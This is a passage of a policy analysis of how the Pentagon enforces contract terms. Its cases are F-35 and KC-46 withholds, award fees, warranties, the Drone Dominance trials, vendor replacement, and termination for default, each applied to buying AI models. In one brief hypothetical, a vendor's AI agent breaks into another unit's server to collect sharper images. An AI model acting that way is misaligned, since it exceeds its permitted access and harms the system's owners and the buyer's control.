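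The audit does not prove that the fees had no effect. A program can fail because the government keeps changing the requirements, even if the contractor manages its part well. An official who pays for good management in that case is using the fee as intended. But that does not excuse officials who paid most of the fee for average work. Gill (2011), in *Why Didn't the DoD Defend their FDO's Listed in GAO Report 06-66?*, reads the audit as an indictment of the officials who set the fees as well as of the contracts.

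The criticism changed the rules. Congress cut one year's Joint Strike Fighter budget by almost $65 million because the program office had carried unpaid fees into later periods, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. In 2009 GAO found that new guidance had improved practice but agencies did not apply it consistently. The rules no longer let a contractor earn a missed award fee later.

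The F-35 program's transfer of unearned delivery fees looks much like the old practice of giving contractors a second chance to earn award fees. The ban on that practice probably did not apply because it covers award fees, and the delivery fee was calculated by formula. An AI contract that pays by formula would therefore need its own rule on what happens to unearned fees.

### Warranties that cost more than they returned

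In the 1970s the Air Force bought reliability improvement warranties on some of the F-16's electronic units. Under this kind of warranty, the vendor repairs failed units for a price fixed in advance, so it earns more when fewer units fail. The arrangement is appealing for software, where one correction can prevent many failures. It is unclear whether the F-16 warranties saved more than they cost, because the best-known audit covers only contracts from 1984 onward.

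By then Congress had made warranties mandatory. *Weapon Systems Warranties*, a law journal article, recounts that Senator Andrews considered warranties the best way to stop slipshod work, while the Pentagon opposed a blanket requirement. The law applied to weapons that cost more than $100,000 each or $10 million in total. The prime contractor had to guarantee that the weapon matched its design, had no defects on delivery and met its essential performance requirements.

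GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996) compared what the Pentagon paid for warranties with what it got back. The auditors found both figures for eight contracts:

| Weapon | Price of the warranties | Value of claims |
|---|---|---|
| F-15E fighter (two contracts) | $12.0 million | $0.4 million |
| F-16 fighter (two contracts) | $43.0 million | $3.9 million |
| C-17 transport (three contracts) | $37.5 million | $0.7 million |
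| Multiple Launch Rocket System (one contract) | $1.6 million | $0.1 million |

Altogether, the Pentagon recovered about 5 cents per dollar spent on warranties. The final return may have been higher, because some of the warranties were still running. An Army study of 36 expired warranties on missile systems found a return of about 45 cents per dollar.

The evidence suggests that claims were low because the military did not claim for many failures, rather than because the warranties led vendors to build better aircraft. Most program officials told GAO that the warranties had improved quality only marginally or not at all. To make a claim, mechanics had to set the broken part aside and wait for a decision, when their job was to get the aircraft flying again. Air Force inspectors estimated that only 15 to 20 percent of failures were recorded on the form that many claims relied on. One Army command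 made 537 claims out of a possible 8,567.

Contractors also contested many claims. On the F-15E, the program office identified 260 possible claims and the contractor accepted 134. Contractors objected that the broken part was missing, or that mechanics had moved it from one aircraft to another. Marking the parts under warranty would have helped mechanics, but in 1987 GAO's *DOD Warranties* had found that only 23 of 97 warranties required the contractor to do so.

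In 1991, the F-16 program office requested a waiver so that it would not have to buy one of these warranties. The request failed after 11 months, and a second failed after eight. The office then bought what GAO called "a warranty in name only". It promised 90 percent mission reliability and 85 percent availability, but the F-16 had already achieved 97.2 and 91 percent, so the contractor took no risk.

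The auditors recommended repealing the law, the Pentagon agreed, and Congress did so in 1997. Officials may still buy a warranty when they expect it to be worth the price.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Was the trigger measurable? | Was the sum large? | Could the government refuse delivery? | Did officials enforce the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 software withhold | Mostly | No, about 3 percent of average procurement cost | Yes, and it did for a year | Mostly |
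| F-35 delivery fee | Yes | Yes in dollars, but on top of base profit | Yes, but it wanted the jets | They moved the unearned money to other work |
| KC-46 withhold | Mostly | Yes, about 20 percent | Yes, but it accepted known defects | Until the pandemic |
| Award fees, 1999–2003 | Often not | Yes, about $8 billion | The fee did not depend on delivery | Rarely |
| Compulsory warranties | Usually, but few people reported failures | Usually not | No, the warranty applied after acceptance | Seldom |

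None of these cases is a controlled test. There was no identical KC-46 program without a withhold to compare against, and F-35 deliveries might have been even later without the fees. Auditors also tend to examine troubled programs, so clauses that worked are less likely to appear in the record.

Still, the KC-46 is good evidence that a large sum and a known defect are not enough to keep a payment withheld. A senior official released the money for a reason unrelated to the cameras. The official may have been right to worry about Boeing, but the government could have helped the company another way, such as with an advance that Boeing had to repay if the tankers failed to meet their specification. An AI contract could require a passing test report before anyone releases withheld money, and deal with a vendor's cash problems separately.

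The right to refuse delivery was also weaker in practice than on paper. The military needed the aircraft and had no quick substitute, and termination for default was daunting after the decades of litigation over the Navy's canceled A-12. The military also came to accept defective aircraft routinely. Since 2018, F-35s have arrived with an average of about 40 approved departures from their specification, some of which have remained unresolved for 15 years. Lockheed was also unlikely to lose future orders. In October 2026, it and the Pentagon agreed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more jets, subject to approval by Congress (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*).

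### What changes when the product is an AI model

Rejecting an AI model should be easier than rejecting a fighter jet. If a new release of the Army's vehicle-finding model fails its test, the Army can keep running the old one and doesn't have to store the new one. This advantage shrinks if the Army accepts a weak first version for limited use and has no older model or rival product to fall back on. Analysts would come to depend on that version, and withdrawing it would become as awkward as grounding the tankers.

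AI models can also be much faster to fix than aircraft. The Air Force expected to spend several years refitting up to 106 tankers, while a vendor can send a corrected model to every user in a day. But software fixes can be slow too. Much of the trouble with TR-3 was in software, and the upgrade still ran about three years late. The software had to work with new processors and sensors and pass flight tests. A model inside an attack drone would face similar constraints, unlike a hosted model that summarizes documents.

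The case against warranties is weaker for commercial AI. GAO's study left out commercial products, and it argued that a contractor cannot spread the cost of a weapon warranty over many customers because the Pentagon is usually the only buyer. A company that licenses the same model to thousands of businesses can spread the cost of correcting it. GAO's argument still applies to a model that a vendor trains only for the Army. In either case, the Army would do better to check a random sample of images than to wait for busy analysts to file claims. The warranty should also require better performance than the model already achieves.

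The greatest difference is that a model can get worse after acceptance. The cameras on the first KC-46 stayed much the same for years, so one list of defects could cover the whole period. If the Army released all the money withheld for a model after the first test, it would have no leverage over the next version. The Army could instead withhold a smaller sum for each release, say $2 million, and pay it after three months of satisfactory checks in the field. If the vendor replaced the model before then, the three months would start again.

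## Renewal, follow-on production and replacement of the vendor

Lockheed could tolerate withheld fees partly because the Pentagon was going to keep buying F-35s. A vendor less sure of future sales has more to lose, because the government can usually stop buying when the current contract period or order ends, without terminating anything or proving fault. The vendor has less reason to worry if the military has no alternative to its product.

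### Four ways to stop buying

An option is the government's right to extend a contract on terms agreed at signing. If the Army licenses its vehicle-finding model for one year with four one-year options, it has promised to buy only one year. Under the standard extension clause, a contracting officer who wants to extend must give preliminary notice, usually 60 days, but no notice is required to let the option lapse. Under the codified FAR, the officer must also confirm before extending that the vendor's performance has been acceptable. The Army could check this by running its 473-image test three months before each year ends. A vendor that passes still has no right to renewal unless the contract grants one.

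Under an indefinite-quantity contract, the government must order a stated minimum and may order up to a ceiling. The minimum must be more than nominal, but it can be tiny compared with the ceiling. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that the drone maker Perennial Autonomy won such a contract in 2026, worth up to $500 million. Once it has ordered the minimum, the Pentagon can stop ordering without notice.

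Under an other transaction (OT) agreement, the Pentagon may give a prototype vendor a production award without a new competition if it chose that vendor competitively and the vendor successfully completed the prototype. Pentagon guidance counts a prototype as successful if it meets the project's main technical goals, meets the metrics in the agreement, or produces an unexpectedly favorable result. That last ground is loose, so a buyer that cares about reliability should include a reliability test in the agreement as a success metric. Rivals can protest awards that break the rule. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which decides bid protests, upheld Oracle's protest against an Army production award to the cloud company REAN Cloud, partly because REAN had not finished the whole prototype.

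A poor performance record can keep a vendor from winning its next contract. Under the codified FAR, a vendor has 14 days to comment on its rating, and someone above the contracting officer reviews any disagreement. Officials generally consider ratings from the previous three years. OTs fall outside this system unless the parties or the buying office include them, so a frontier developer that has held only OTs may have no formal record.

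| Way to stop | Notice | Cost to the government | Possible legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let an option lapse | None | Nothing for the later years | Weak without proof of bad faith |
| Order only the minimum | None | The minimum order | A claim if the government buys less, or a protest against some orders to rivals |
| Make no follow-on award after a prototype | Whatever the OT requires | A new competition, if the need remains | Little for the vendor, though rivals may protest an award that breaks the rule |
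| Prefer a vendor with a better record | A chance to comment on the rating | The next competition | A protest against the award or a claim about the rating |

Protests are hard to win. In *Red Cat Holdings, Inc* (2026), the drone company Red Cat argued that a Defense Logistics Agency order for drones fell outside the scope of the underlying contract. GAO denied the protest in July. A company that wants to replace a failing vendor also has to compete at the right time. The law firm Pillsbury describes an August 2025 appeals court ruling against Percipient.ai, which had accused an intelligence agency of ignoring its AI platform. The company had no standing to protest because it had not submitted a bid.

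### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon's most direct experiment in buying by trial results is the Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion plan to buy small attack drones in four phases. In each phase, troops fly the drones in a competition called a Gauntlet, and the winners receive fixed-price orders under prototype OTs. According to the program, vendors who miss one phase may apply for later ones. In effect, the Pentagon decides about every six months whether to buy from each vendor again.

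S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), which the Navy's contracting center at Crane, Indiana, issued in April, sets out the terms for the second phase. Companies first brought drones to a qualifying event at their own expense. The best then received a paid order for 120 drones, due two weeks before the Gauntlet. A vendor that missed the deadline would be out of the competition and forfeit payment for the whole order, which is $540,000 before munitions at the long-range price of $4,500 per drone.

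About five vendors in each of two missions, long-range strike and close-quarters assault, were to receive orders, ranging from 8,000 drones for first place to 4,000 for fifth. Vendors that deliver within five months get the full price, and those that take up to eight months get 20 percent less. After eight months, the government may cancel any undelivered part of the order. Late deliveries may also count against the vendor in later phases.

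| | Gauntlet I, early 2026 | Gauntlet II, late summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the trial | 26 | 19 |
| Companies that won a place | 11 | 9 |
| Drones ordered | 30,000 in official statements, 22,320 on the program's tracker | About 60,000 planned |
| Drones delivered | 13,440 by August 25 | Due within five months of each order |

The figures for the first trial come from company lists in DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) and from Roblin's account of the tracker. Roblin does not explain the gap between the two order totals. For the second phase, the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* counts 49 companies at the qualifier. Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) lists the winners and the 19 companies that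 reached the trial.

An earlier win did little to protect a vendor. All 11 first-round winners seem to have entered the second-phase qualifier, two of them apparently under new names, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*. Only four won again: Neros, Skycutter, ModalAI and Perennial, which had replaced a related company, Napatree. Of the other second-round winners, three had lost in the first round and two were new. Skycutter, which had won the first Gauntlet by nearly 12 points, came fourth in long-range strike in the second and did not place in close quarters.

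Completing deliveries did not guarantee a vendor further orders. By late August only three companies had delivered their full first-round orders, and two of them, Griffon Aerospace and Ukrainian Defense Drones, won nothing in September. Perennial, for which the tracker showed no deliveries, won long-range strike and an order for 8,000 drones. Roblin suggests that the handover from Napatree may have complicated the records, and he attributes most of the delays to a shortage of parts from outside China. Neros received a bonus order for 2,000 more drones because it finished first. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Neros then won orders for 14,000 in the second phase. The April request had promised that number for one first place and one third.

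Acceptance is also a separate step from delivery. Every drone that Skycutter, ModalAI and Ukrainian Defense Drones had delivered was still awaiting inspection in late August. The cause could be faulty parts or slow paperwork.

Because orders depend on rank, a small difference in score can cost a vendor a large order. Fifth place in long-range strike was worth $18 million in drones at the April prices, and sixth place was worth nothing. In the first Gauntlet, according to DroneXL (2026), the bottom seven winners finished within three points of one another. If the second Gauntlet was as close, luck may have decided some orders. A vendor would struggle to show that, because the request rules out debriefings and keeps the score calculations secret. As of early December, there appears to have been no public bid protest against the program.

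### What the trials measured

The first Gauntlet mostly tested whether a soldier with two hours' training could fly a drone to a target and hit it, although the Pentagon describes the drones as "artificial intelligence-enabled". Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* describes missions that included a 10-kilometer run through waypoints to a net and a flight one room deep into a building. Officials warned that a capable drone could score worse than a simpler one that was easier to use. The winner was a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera and can control over a fiber-optic cable to defeat jamming. In Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), a company representative called many rival designs "quite overengineered".

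Autonomy could affect the results more in the second Gauntlet, because troops flew the drones under jamming and without satellite navigation, where a drone that can finish an attack by itself has an advantage. The request listed automatic target recognition, control of several drones by one person and navigation without a radio link as features of interest, but did not require any of them. Neros won the close-quarters part with a drone that, by the company's account, can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. But a team could still win through good piloting, so the ranking does not measure the software alone.

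The government fixed the price in advance, so price was more a condition of entry than a scored criterion. Officials also scored supply chains and production capacity, which are unrelated to how a drone behaves.

There is better evidence that the drones fly reliably than that they choose the right targets. All 11 long-range drones reached 15 kilometers in the second trial, whereas only 24 percent had reached 10 kilometers in the first. Troops flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone types, or about 81 each. Even if one type never failed in 81 independent flights, that would show only that it was at least 96 percent reliable, at 95 percent confidence. If those flights were split evenly among four sets of conditions, the figure would fall to about 86 percent for each. That is enough evidence to choose between cheap single-use drones, but far too little to show that a drone rarely attacks the wrong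 target. The published criteria mention strike accuracy and the operator's mental workload, but they do not list wrong-target attacks or failed abort commands as separate measures.

The third phase puts more emphasis on software. Its documents, on NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* page, include a software safety program for armed drones and a guide to the data that vendors must supply for a safety review. These could make safe behavior a condition of the next order, although a document review is weaker evidence than a trial in which the drone has to abort.

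### When the vendor believes the threat

The Pentagon can drop a drone maker easily because it has eight others and soldiers learn a new drone in hours. A model that analysts use every day is harder to replace. The Army has to connect the new model to its software, rewrite its instructions, test it and retrain the analysts. Replacing it makes financial sense only if

yearly gain from the better model × years of use > cost of switching

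In the earlier example, a model that found 98 percent of vehicles led the Army to spend $3 million a year on rechecking, or $6 million over two years. If switching costs $8 million, the Army will keep the poor model, and a vendor that can work this out has little reason to improve it. If preparation cuts the switching cost to $2 million, the Army gains $4 million by switching. If the preparation costs $1 million, it pays for itself when the chance of needing it is above one in four, before counting any effect on the vendor's behavior.

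Most of the preparation for replacing a vendor has to happen while that vendor is still performing well. The Army should own its labeled images, logs and analysts' corrections, in a format that another company can read. Its software should send images to the model through a documented interface, so that a second model can replace the first. The second model should already have passed the same test on the Army's own system, using instructions written for that model. A replacement vendor can be on an approved list before any of these steps have been taken.

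Drone Dominance solves only part of the problem of replacing a vendor. S2MARTS gives the government limited rights in technical data, which generally prevent it from having a second company build the first one's design. The government prefers published interfaces but does not require them, so a military unit that changes drones may also have to change ground stations. The program also depends on having several finished products to choose from. This is expensive for drones, but perhaps less so for AI models that companies already sell commercially.

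NSPM-11 orders agencies to onboard models from several vendors. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Tillipman links the memorandum to the government's dependence on single suppliers and adds that its effect will depend on the wording of individual contracts. Onboarding removes one delay, since a model needs permission to run on a classified network before it can replace another there, but it does not show that the new model can do the same job.

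The best evidence on how long replacement takes comes from the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The administration began moving to other companies' models in February 2026. When the memorandum appeared four months later, in June, the National Security Agency was still using Claude Mythos despite strong political pressure to leave, and the memorandum allowed waivers for such cases. There seems to be no published figure for how long a full replacement took. An agency may keep a model because it is better rather than because it is hard to remove, but in either case the vendor has less reason to fear non-renewal.

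### Short commitments and safety work

The main objection to frequent renewal decisions is that they discourage investment in features only the military needs. A stop command that works without a network connection, or a log that investigators can read after a drone is lost, may have few civilian buyers. Suppose such a feature costs $6 million to develop and each order brings the vendor $4 million in profit before that cost. In Drone Dominance, 4 of 11 first-round winners won again. A vendor with the same odds would expect about $5.5 million from the current order and the next one, which is less than the development cost, so it would not build the feature. With two guaranteed orders, it would expect $8 million and might build it.

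The program's defenders can reply that publishing quantities and prices in advance guarantees demand to the industry, though not to any one company. This has attracted many entrants. AI companies also don't necessarily want long, rigid contracts, since Bowne found that they valued quick awards and room to revise the work. Senator Jeanne Shaheen complained that six months between Gauntlets was too long, because Ukrainian manufacturers had told her they revised their drones every two weeks.

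But published demand helps safety work only if safety affects who gets the orders. A company that spends $6 million on preventing wrong-target attacks gains nothing in a trial that counts only hits, however long the contract runs. The Army could score wrong-target attacks in the trial and pay separately for the military-specific work, with the right to reuse the resulting tests on other vendors' models. The first vendor would then recover its cost even if it lost the next order, and its replacement would face the same tests.

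## Termination for default and for convenience

Termination lets the government end a contract early, rather than keep a bad model until the current period runs out and then decline to renew. The government can terminate for default if the vendor fails to perform, and the vendor may then have to return money and help pay for a replacement. The government can also terminate for convenience, in which case it alleges no fault and pays for the work done so far.

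Suppose the Army has hired a vendor under an ordinary FAR contract to train its vehicle-finding model for a fixed $100 million. The vendor has to pass the 473-image test by September 30 with no more than one miss. It has spent $40 million and received $30 million in advance, and the Army has not yet accepted anything.

### From a failed test to a terminated contract

The codified FAR's standard clause, *52.249-8 Default (Fixed-Price Supply and Service)*, lets the government terminate for default if the vendor delivers late, makes so little progress that it endangers the contract, or breaks any other term. A vendor that hasn't passed the test by September 30 is late, and the contracting officer may terminate without warning. On the other two grounds, the officer must first send a cure notice that specifies the failure and gives the vendor at least 10 days to fix it. Ten days is enough to restore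 an earlier version of a model but rarely enough to retrain one, so an AI contract should probably set a longer period.

Under *49.402-3 Procedure for default*, contracting staff, technical staff and a lawyer review the case before the government chooses a type of termination. Where practicable, the contracting officer sends a show-cause notice, which asks the vendor to explain why the contract should not end. The officer may treat silence as an admission that the vendor has no valid explanation. The government can lose the right to terminate over a missed deadline if it seems to waive that deadline. For example, if the Army keeps offering new test attempts after the deadline, the officer has to set a new date in writing before terminating for lateness.

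In its reply, the vendor will usually offer an excuse. The standard clause excuses failures from causes that were beyond the vendor's control and not its fault, such as a fire, an epidemic, unusually severe weather or the government's own acts. The Army's vendor might show that the Army supplied the training images three months late. A subcontractor's failure excuses the vendor only if the cause was beyond both companies' control and the vendor could not have bought the same thing elsewhere in time. A prime contractor whose model supplier refuses to continue would therefore have a weak excuse.

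The officer then weighs the failure and the excuses against practical matters such as how soon another company could deliver and how much the government depends on this vendor. The termination notice must state which acts or omissions constitute the default and that the vendor has a right to appeal.

After that, the Army may buy a similar model elsewhere and charge the vendor the extra cost. If the replacement costs $115 million instead of $100 million, the vendor owes $15 million. According to SamSearch's *49.402 Termination of fixed-price contracts for default*, the vendor is also liable for other damages, whether or not the government buys a replacement. Because the replacement must be similar, the Army could not charge the vendor for upgrading to a much more capable model. If a newer model is cheaper, the Army has no extra cost to recover.

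The Army may also demand partly finished work that the vendor made specifically for the contract. The clause dates from 1984 and lists tools, dies and jigs along with "information", so it is unclear whether partially trained model weights qualify. An AI contract should list them explicitly.

### Who has to prove what

The government has to justify a default termination. PubKGroup, a legal news service, describes an Air Force case in which the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals treated such a termination as essentially a government claim. The vendor can challenge the termination before a board like this one or the Court of Federal Claims, and either will decide the matter afresh. Inside Government Contracts' *It Makes No Deference* (2023) explains that the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from both, confirmed this in Eagle Peak, although the contractor still lost. A board could therefore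 examine the Army's test logs and hear the vendor's statisticians, rather than consider only whether the contracting officer had acted sensibly.

Missing a deadline is normally enough to justify termination for default, and the vendor has to prove an excuse. PubKGroup gives the example of O-Tech Solutions, which had finished 95 percent of a cable installation when the Air Force terminated its contract. The board agreed that the company had missed the deadline but excused the delay because O-Tech had spent weeks waiting for agency approvals.

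A default termination is harder for the government to justify before the deadline. Under the Federal Circuit's *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. United States* (2009), it must show that the contracting officer reasonably believed there was "no reasonable likelihood" of timely completion. That belief must rest on "tangible, direct evidence", such as the vendor's own statements. Contractors do lose these cases. According to Bloomberg Government's *VA Properly Ended Mechanical Contract for Delays, Court Rules* (2026), the same court in May 2026 upheld the termination of an air-conditioning contractor that had not shown it could meet its deadline.

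If the government cannot prove default, or the vendor proves that its default was excusable, the standard clause converts the termination into one for convenience. The Army then owes what it would have owed if it had terminated for convenience from the start, plus any interest.

### What the vendor gets in a termination for convenience

In a termination for convenience, a FAR vendor ordinarily recovers its costs, reasonable termination expenses and a reasonable profit on the work it has done. If it was heading for a loss on the whole contract, it gets no profit and the payment shrinks in proportion:

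payment = costs so far × (contract price / expected total cost) + termination expenses

The table assumes $3 million in termination expenses, a 10 percent profit and a replacement that costs $115 million. The last column also assumes that the vendor would have needed $125 million to finish.

| Millions of dollars | Default upheld | Convenience | Convenience, vendor heading for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
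| Total the vendor keeps or receives | 0 | 47 | 35 |
| Change from the $30 million advance | returns 30 | receives 17 more | receives 5 more |
| Extra replacement cost charged to the vendor | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Vendor's profit or loss | −58 | +4 | −8 |
| Army's total spending, including the replacement | 100 | 162 | 150 |

An appeal over the type of termination would thus be worth $62 million to a vendor that had been on course for a profit.

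Officials can terminate a contract for convenience without proving anything about the vendor, but they may not do so in bad faith. Courts presume that officials act honestly, so a vendor alleging bad faith needs clear and convincing evidence of something like an intent to injure it. A vendor whose model has just failed a test would find that very difficult to prove.

The vendor currently has a year to submit its settlement proposal. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a proposed rule from June, would shorten this to 90 days and let officials decide whether to audit the proposal. Inflating the proposal is risky because settlement proposals count as claims under the false claims laws, according to Schwabe's *Part 49* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new rules.

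The terms are simpler for commercial purchases, where the FAR term for termination for default is "termination for cause" and Part 49 serves only as guidance. SamSearch's *12.403 Termination* advises officers to terminate only when it is in the government's best interests and to consult a lawyer before terminating for cause. In a termination for convenience, the vendor receives the percentage of the price that matches the percentage of work completed, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. If the Army ends a $24 million annual subscription after five months, it owes $10 million plus those charges. This formula is harder to apply to a permanent license, because the vendor can argue that it finished the work when it delivered the software.

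Termination rights are optional in an OT, but leaving out a convenience clause can be expensive for the government. In a lease dispute described in PubKGroup's *Government Terminated for Default*, the board found a default termination unjustified. Because the lease had no convenience clause, the board could not treat the termination as one for convenience. The termination was therefore a breach, and the contractor could recover damages. An OT without such a clause could lead to the same result for the Army, and the damages might include profits on work the vendor never did.

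### The A-12

The longest dispute over a default termination concerned the A-12, a stealth aircraft for the Navy's carriers. In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it at a fixed price of up to $4.8 billion. The first aircraft was due in June 1990. When the companies missed that date, the Navy imposed a new deadline of December 1991. By late 1990 the companies doubted that they could fly the aircraft even by March 1992.

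On December 17, 1990, the Navy sent a cure notice with a deadline of January 2. The companies replied that the schedule and some specifications, including weight, were impossible to meet and therefore unenforceable. They offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss if the Navy would reimburse their remaining costs. In one meeting they told officials that "Mother [N]ature won't allow correction of all defects." The contracting officer terminated for default on January 7, 1991.

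By then the companies had spent $3.88 billion, and the government had paid them $2.68 billion. The Navy demanded the return of about $1.35 billion in payments for work it had never accepted. The companies sued to convert the termination to one for convenience and recover their other costs.

| Year | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Court of Federal Claims | Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had effectively forced the decision, so the termination became one for convenience and the companies won $1.2 billion |
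| 1999 | Federal Circuit | Reversed, because the termination was related to performance |
| 2001 | Court of Federal Claims | Default justified, because the companies would not meet the December 1991 date |
| 2003 | Federal Circuit | Sent the case back, because the trial court had used the wrong test |
| 2007 | Court of Federal Claims | Default justified on the evidence as a whole |
| 2009 | Federal Circuit | Agreed |
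| 2011 | Supreme Court | Threw out the 2009 ruling and left the money where it was |

The $1.2 billion award was the companies' costs minus what the government had already paid. The 1999 reversal matters for AI contracts that attract political attention because it means pressure from a defense secretary does not by itself invalidate a default termination.

The Navy had changed the dates for the prototypes but not for the production aircraft, so the contract no longer had a workable completion date. The companies argued that nobody could then judge whether they were on time. In its 2009 ruling, the Federal Circuit rejected that argument and looked at the missed milestones, the companies' finances and their own admissions. A Navy manager had testified that the companies' worst-case estimate could bankrupt them both. An AI developer that answers a cure notice by saying that no current model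 can meet the threshold may be supplying the same kind of evidence.

The Supreme Court case was about secrecy. The companies argued that their default was excused because the government had withheld what it had learned about building stealth aircraft in the B-2 and F-117A programs. The government let ten members of the companies' legal team see secret material, but two depositions revealed more than the lawyers were allowed to know. The trial court then ended the inquiry, and the companies lost their defense.

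The justices held unanimously that this was unfair. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, if state secrets prevent a court from hearing a plausible defense, the court should not enforce the claim and should leave both sides with the money and property they had when the suit began. The government could not recover its $1.35 billion, and the companies could not collect their $1.2 billion.

One issue was still unresolved when the parties settled in January 2014. The Justice Department's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation* valued the settlement at $400 million, all in goods and services. The government paid nothing, and General Dynamics gave a credit of about $200 million toward a destroyer. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, provided three EA-18G jets and a credit on another contract.

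After 23 years, the Navy received less than a third of what it had demanded. AJOT's *Boeing, General Dynamics reach $400 mln A-12 settlement with Navy* reported that the ruling the Supreme Court threw out could have cost the companies $3 billion with interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Suit filed in ’91 over aircraft settled* (2014) reported that about 60 lawyers were at one point working on the case full-time. The Navy secretary nevertheless argued that the litigation had saved billions. That is plausible if the alternative was to pay $1.2 billion and give up its $1.35 billion claim.

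### A roof at Rock Island Arsenal

A much smaller case from 2026 shows how the government can lose even when it has good reason to complain about a contractor. The Army hired Jaxon Construction to replace a roof at Rock Island Arsenal for about $439,000. Jaxon submitted plans late, the Army rejected several of them, and no roofing work had begun when the Army terminated the contract for default.

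On June 24, 2026, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals converted the termination to one for convenience. National Law Review's *ASBCA Converts Default Termination to Termination for Convenience* (2026) explains that the board accepted many of the Army's criticisms but found no proof that Jaxon could not finish in a realistic time. The roofing material could not be installed in winter, and witnesses testified that about 90 percent of outdoor contracts at the arsenal needed a winter pause. The Army had also found faults in Jaxon's revised safety plan without telling the company what they were. The board reasoned that these faults made the plan unacceptable but did not show that Jaxon was incapable of fixing it.

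The Army argued that Jaxon had refused to perform by proposing to finish in spring. The board disagreed because Jaxon had kept revising its documents and asking for meetings. The A-12 companies had also kept working, but they insisted they could not finish under the existing contract, whereas Jaxon asked for a delay that the Army's own staff had expected. PilieroMazza's *Not So Fast* notes that the board decided the case under its small-claims procedures, so the decision sets no precedent. It still illustrates the existing rule.

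### Three ways a model can fail

A missed reliability threshold is the best ground for default if the contract requires the vendor to pass a stated test by a stated date, because the failure is then as easy to prove as a late delivery. The Navy relied on a similarly measurable requirement when it terminated a contractor that had never assembled the required team of 20 qualified professionals, according to a court opinion in a Supreme Court (2026) filing.

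A contract that requires only "99 percent reliability" is weaker. Suppose the Army's model misses two of the 473 images and fails the test, even though it found 99.6 percent of the vehicles. The vendor had the burden of proof in the test, but in an appeal the Army would have to prove that the model's reliability is below 99 percent, and two misses don't show that. With 24 misses, or about 95 percent reliability, the Army would have little trouble proving it.

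The Army should usually wait for the deadline, too. If the model finds 96 percent of vehicles in June, the vendor may well have a better version by September, so it is hard to prove that the vendor cannot succeed. An officer who wants to act early would do better to ask for a recovery plan and record the answer.

Dangerous behavior that the contract never mentions is a much weaker ground for default termination. Suppose the vendor supplies an AI agent to collect images for the model, and the agent breaks into another unit's server to get sharper ones. The Army can disconnect the agent immediately without terminating the contract. But to terminate for default, the Army must show that the vendor broke a promise, and the vendor can reply that it promised to find vehicles and did so. The Army might rely on a general security clause or, in a commercial purchase, on the standard warranty that the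 product is fit for its described purpose. AI-specific termination terms, which recent White House orders call for, would help only if they covered this behavior.

Courts can uphold a default termination on any ground that existed at the time, even if the contracting officer gave a different reason. If the vendor had also missed its test deadline, the Army could defend the termination on that ground. Otherwise, termination for convenience is the safer choice.

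If a model's performance declines after acceptance, the Army's remedy depends on what it bought. If it bought a fixed copy of the model, it generally has a claim only under a warranty or for a hidden defect. If it bought a hosted service with a monthly performance threshold, a month below that threshold breaches the contract, and the contracting officer can send a cure notice.

The vendor will probably blame a change in conditions. The standard clause excuses failures caused by acts of the government, which could include the Army's switch to a new camera. It also excuses those caused by "acts of God or of the public enemy", which arguably covers an enemy's new camouflage netting. The Army could answer that it hired the vendor to find hidden trucks. Rerunning the original test images would help show whether the model or the conditions in the field have changed.

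### Why officials often choose convenience

If a default termination is overturned, it normally becomes a termination for convenience, so the Army might seem to risk little by alleging fault. In the $100 million example, even a 50 percent chance of winning is worth $31 million on average, before legal costs. On a contract like that, paying a failing vendor $47 million to avoid a dispute could be a poor use of public money.

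The government can end many AI contracts for convenience at little extra cost. If the Army pays $2 million a month for a hosted model, for example, it would owe roughly the cost of the months it has used. Proving default might save a few million dollars at most, and it would require lawyers, testers and perhaps years of staff time. The vendor would have reason to fight beyond the money at stake, because a default goes on its record. An official who may need the same company's next model therefore has little reason to pursue a default.

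If the Army terminates for convenience, it pays the vendor for work it cannot use, and other vendors may fear default less and take cure notices less seriously. Officials usually cannot switch to a termination for default later. *A Termination for Convenience Is Not a Termination for Default*, from Florida Construction Legal Updates, discusses the Williams Building case, in which the State Department could not end a contract for convenience and later treat the contractor as if it had defaulted.

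The rules also allow a no-cost cancellation, in which neither side pays the other. A vendor facing a credible default case might accept one to keep a default termination off its record. However the contract ends, the Army can still describe the failed tests in the vendor's performance rating.

### When the test data are secret

A default case depends on evidence that the Army may not want to share, because its test images may reveal what a sensor can see or where a drone has flown. But a vendor cannot fix faults it does not know about, which is partly why the Army lost against Jaxon. Even if the images stay secret, a cure notice should at least describe the failures by type, such as errors on half-hidden trucks viewed through haze from high altitude.

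Secrecy causes more trouble in an appeal, where the vendor's lawyers and experts may need clearances before they can argue that the Army mislabeled the images. If state secrets block a plausible defense, the A-12 rule could let the vendor keep its $30 million advance and the Army keep whatever it had not yet paid. The Supreme Court suggested that contractors and the government could allow for this when they negotiate progress payments. If the Army plans to use a classified test, it therefore has a reason to pay less in advance, and the vendor has a reason to ask for more.

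The Army also can't count on keeping an unclassified dispute private. In June 2026 the Armed Services Board refused the Army Corps of Engineers' request to withhold a decision from publication, Covington reports. The board found that the Freedom of Information Act and its own rules required it to publish.

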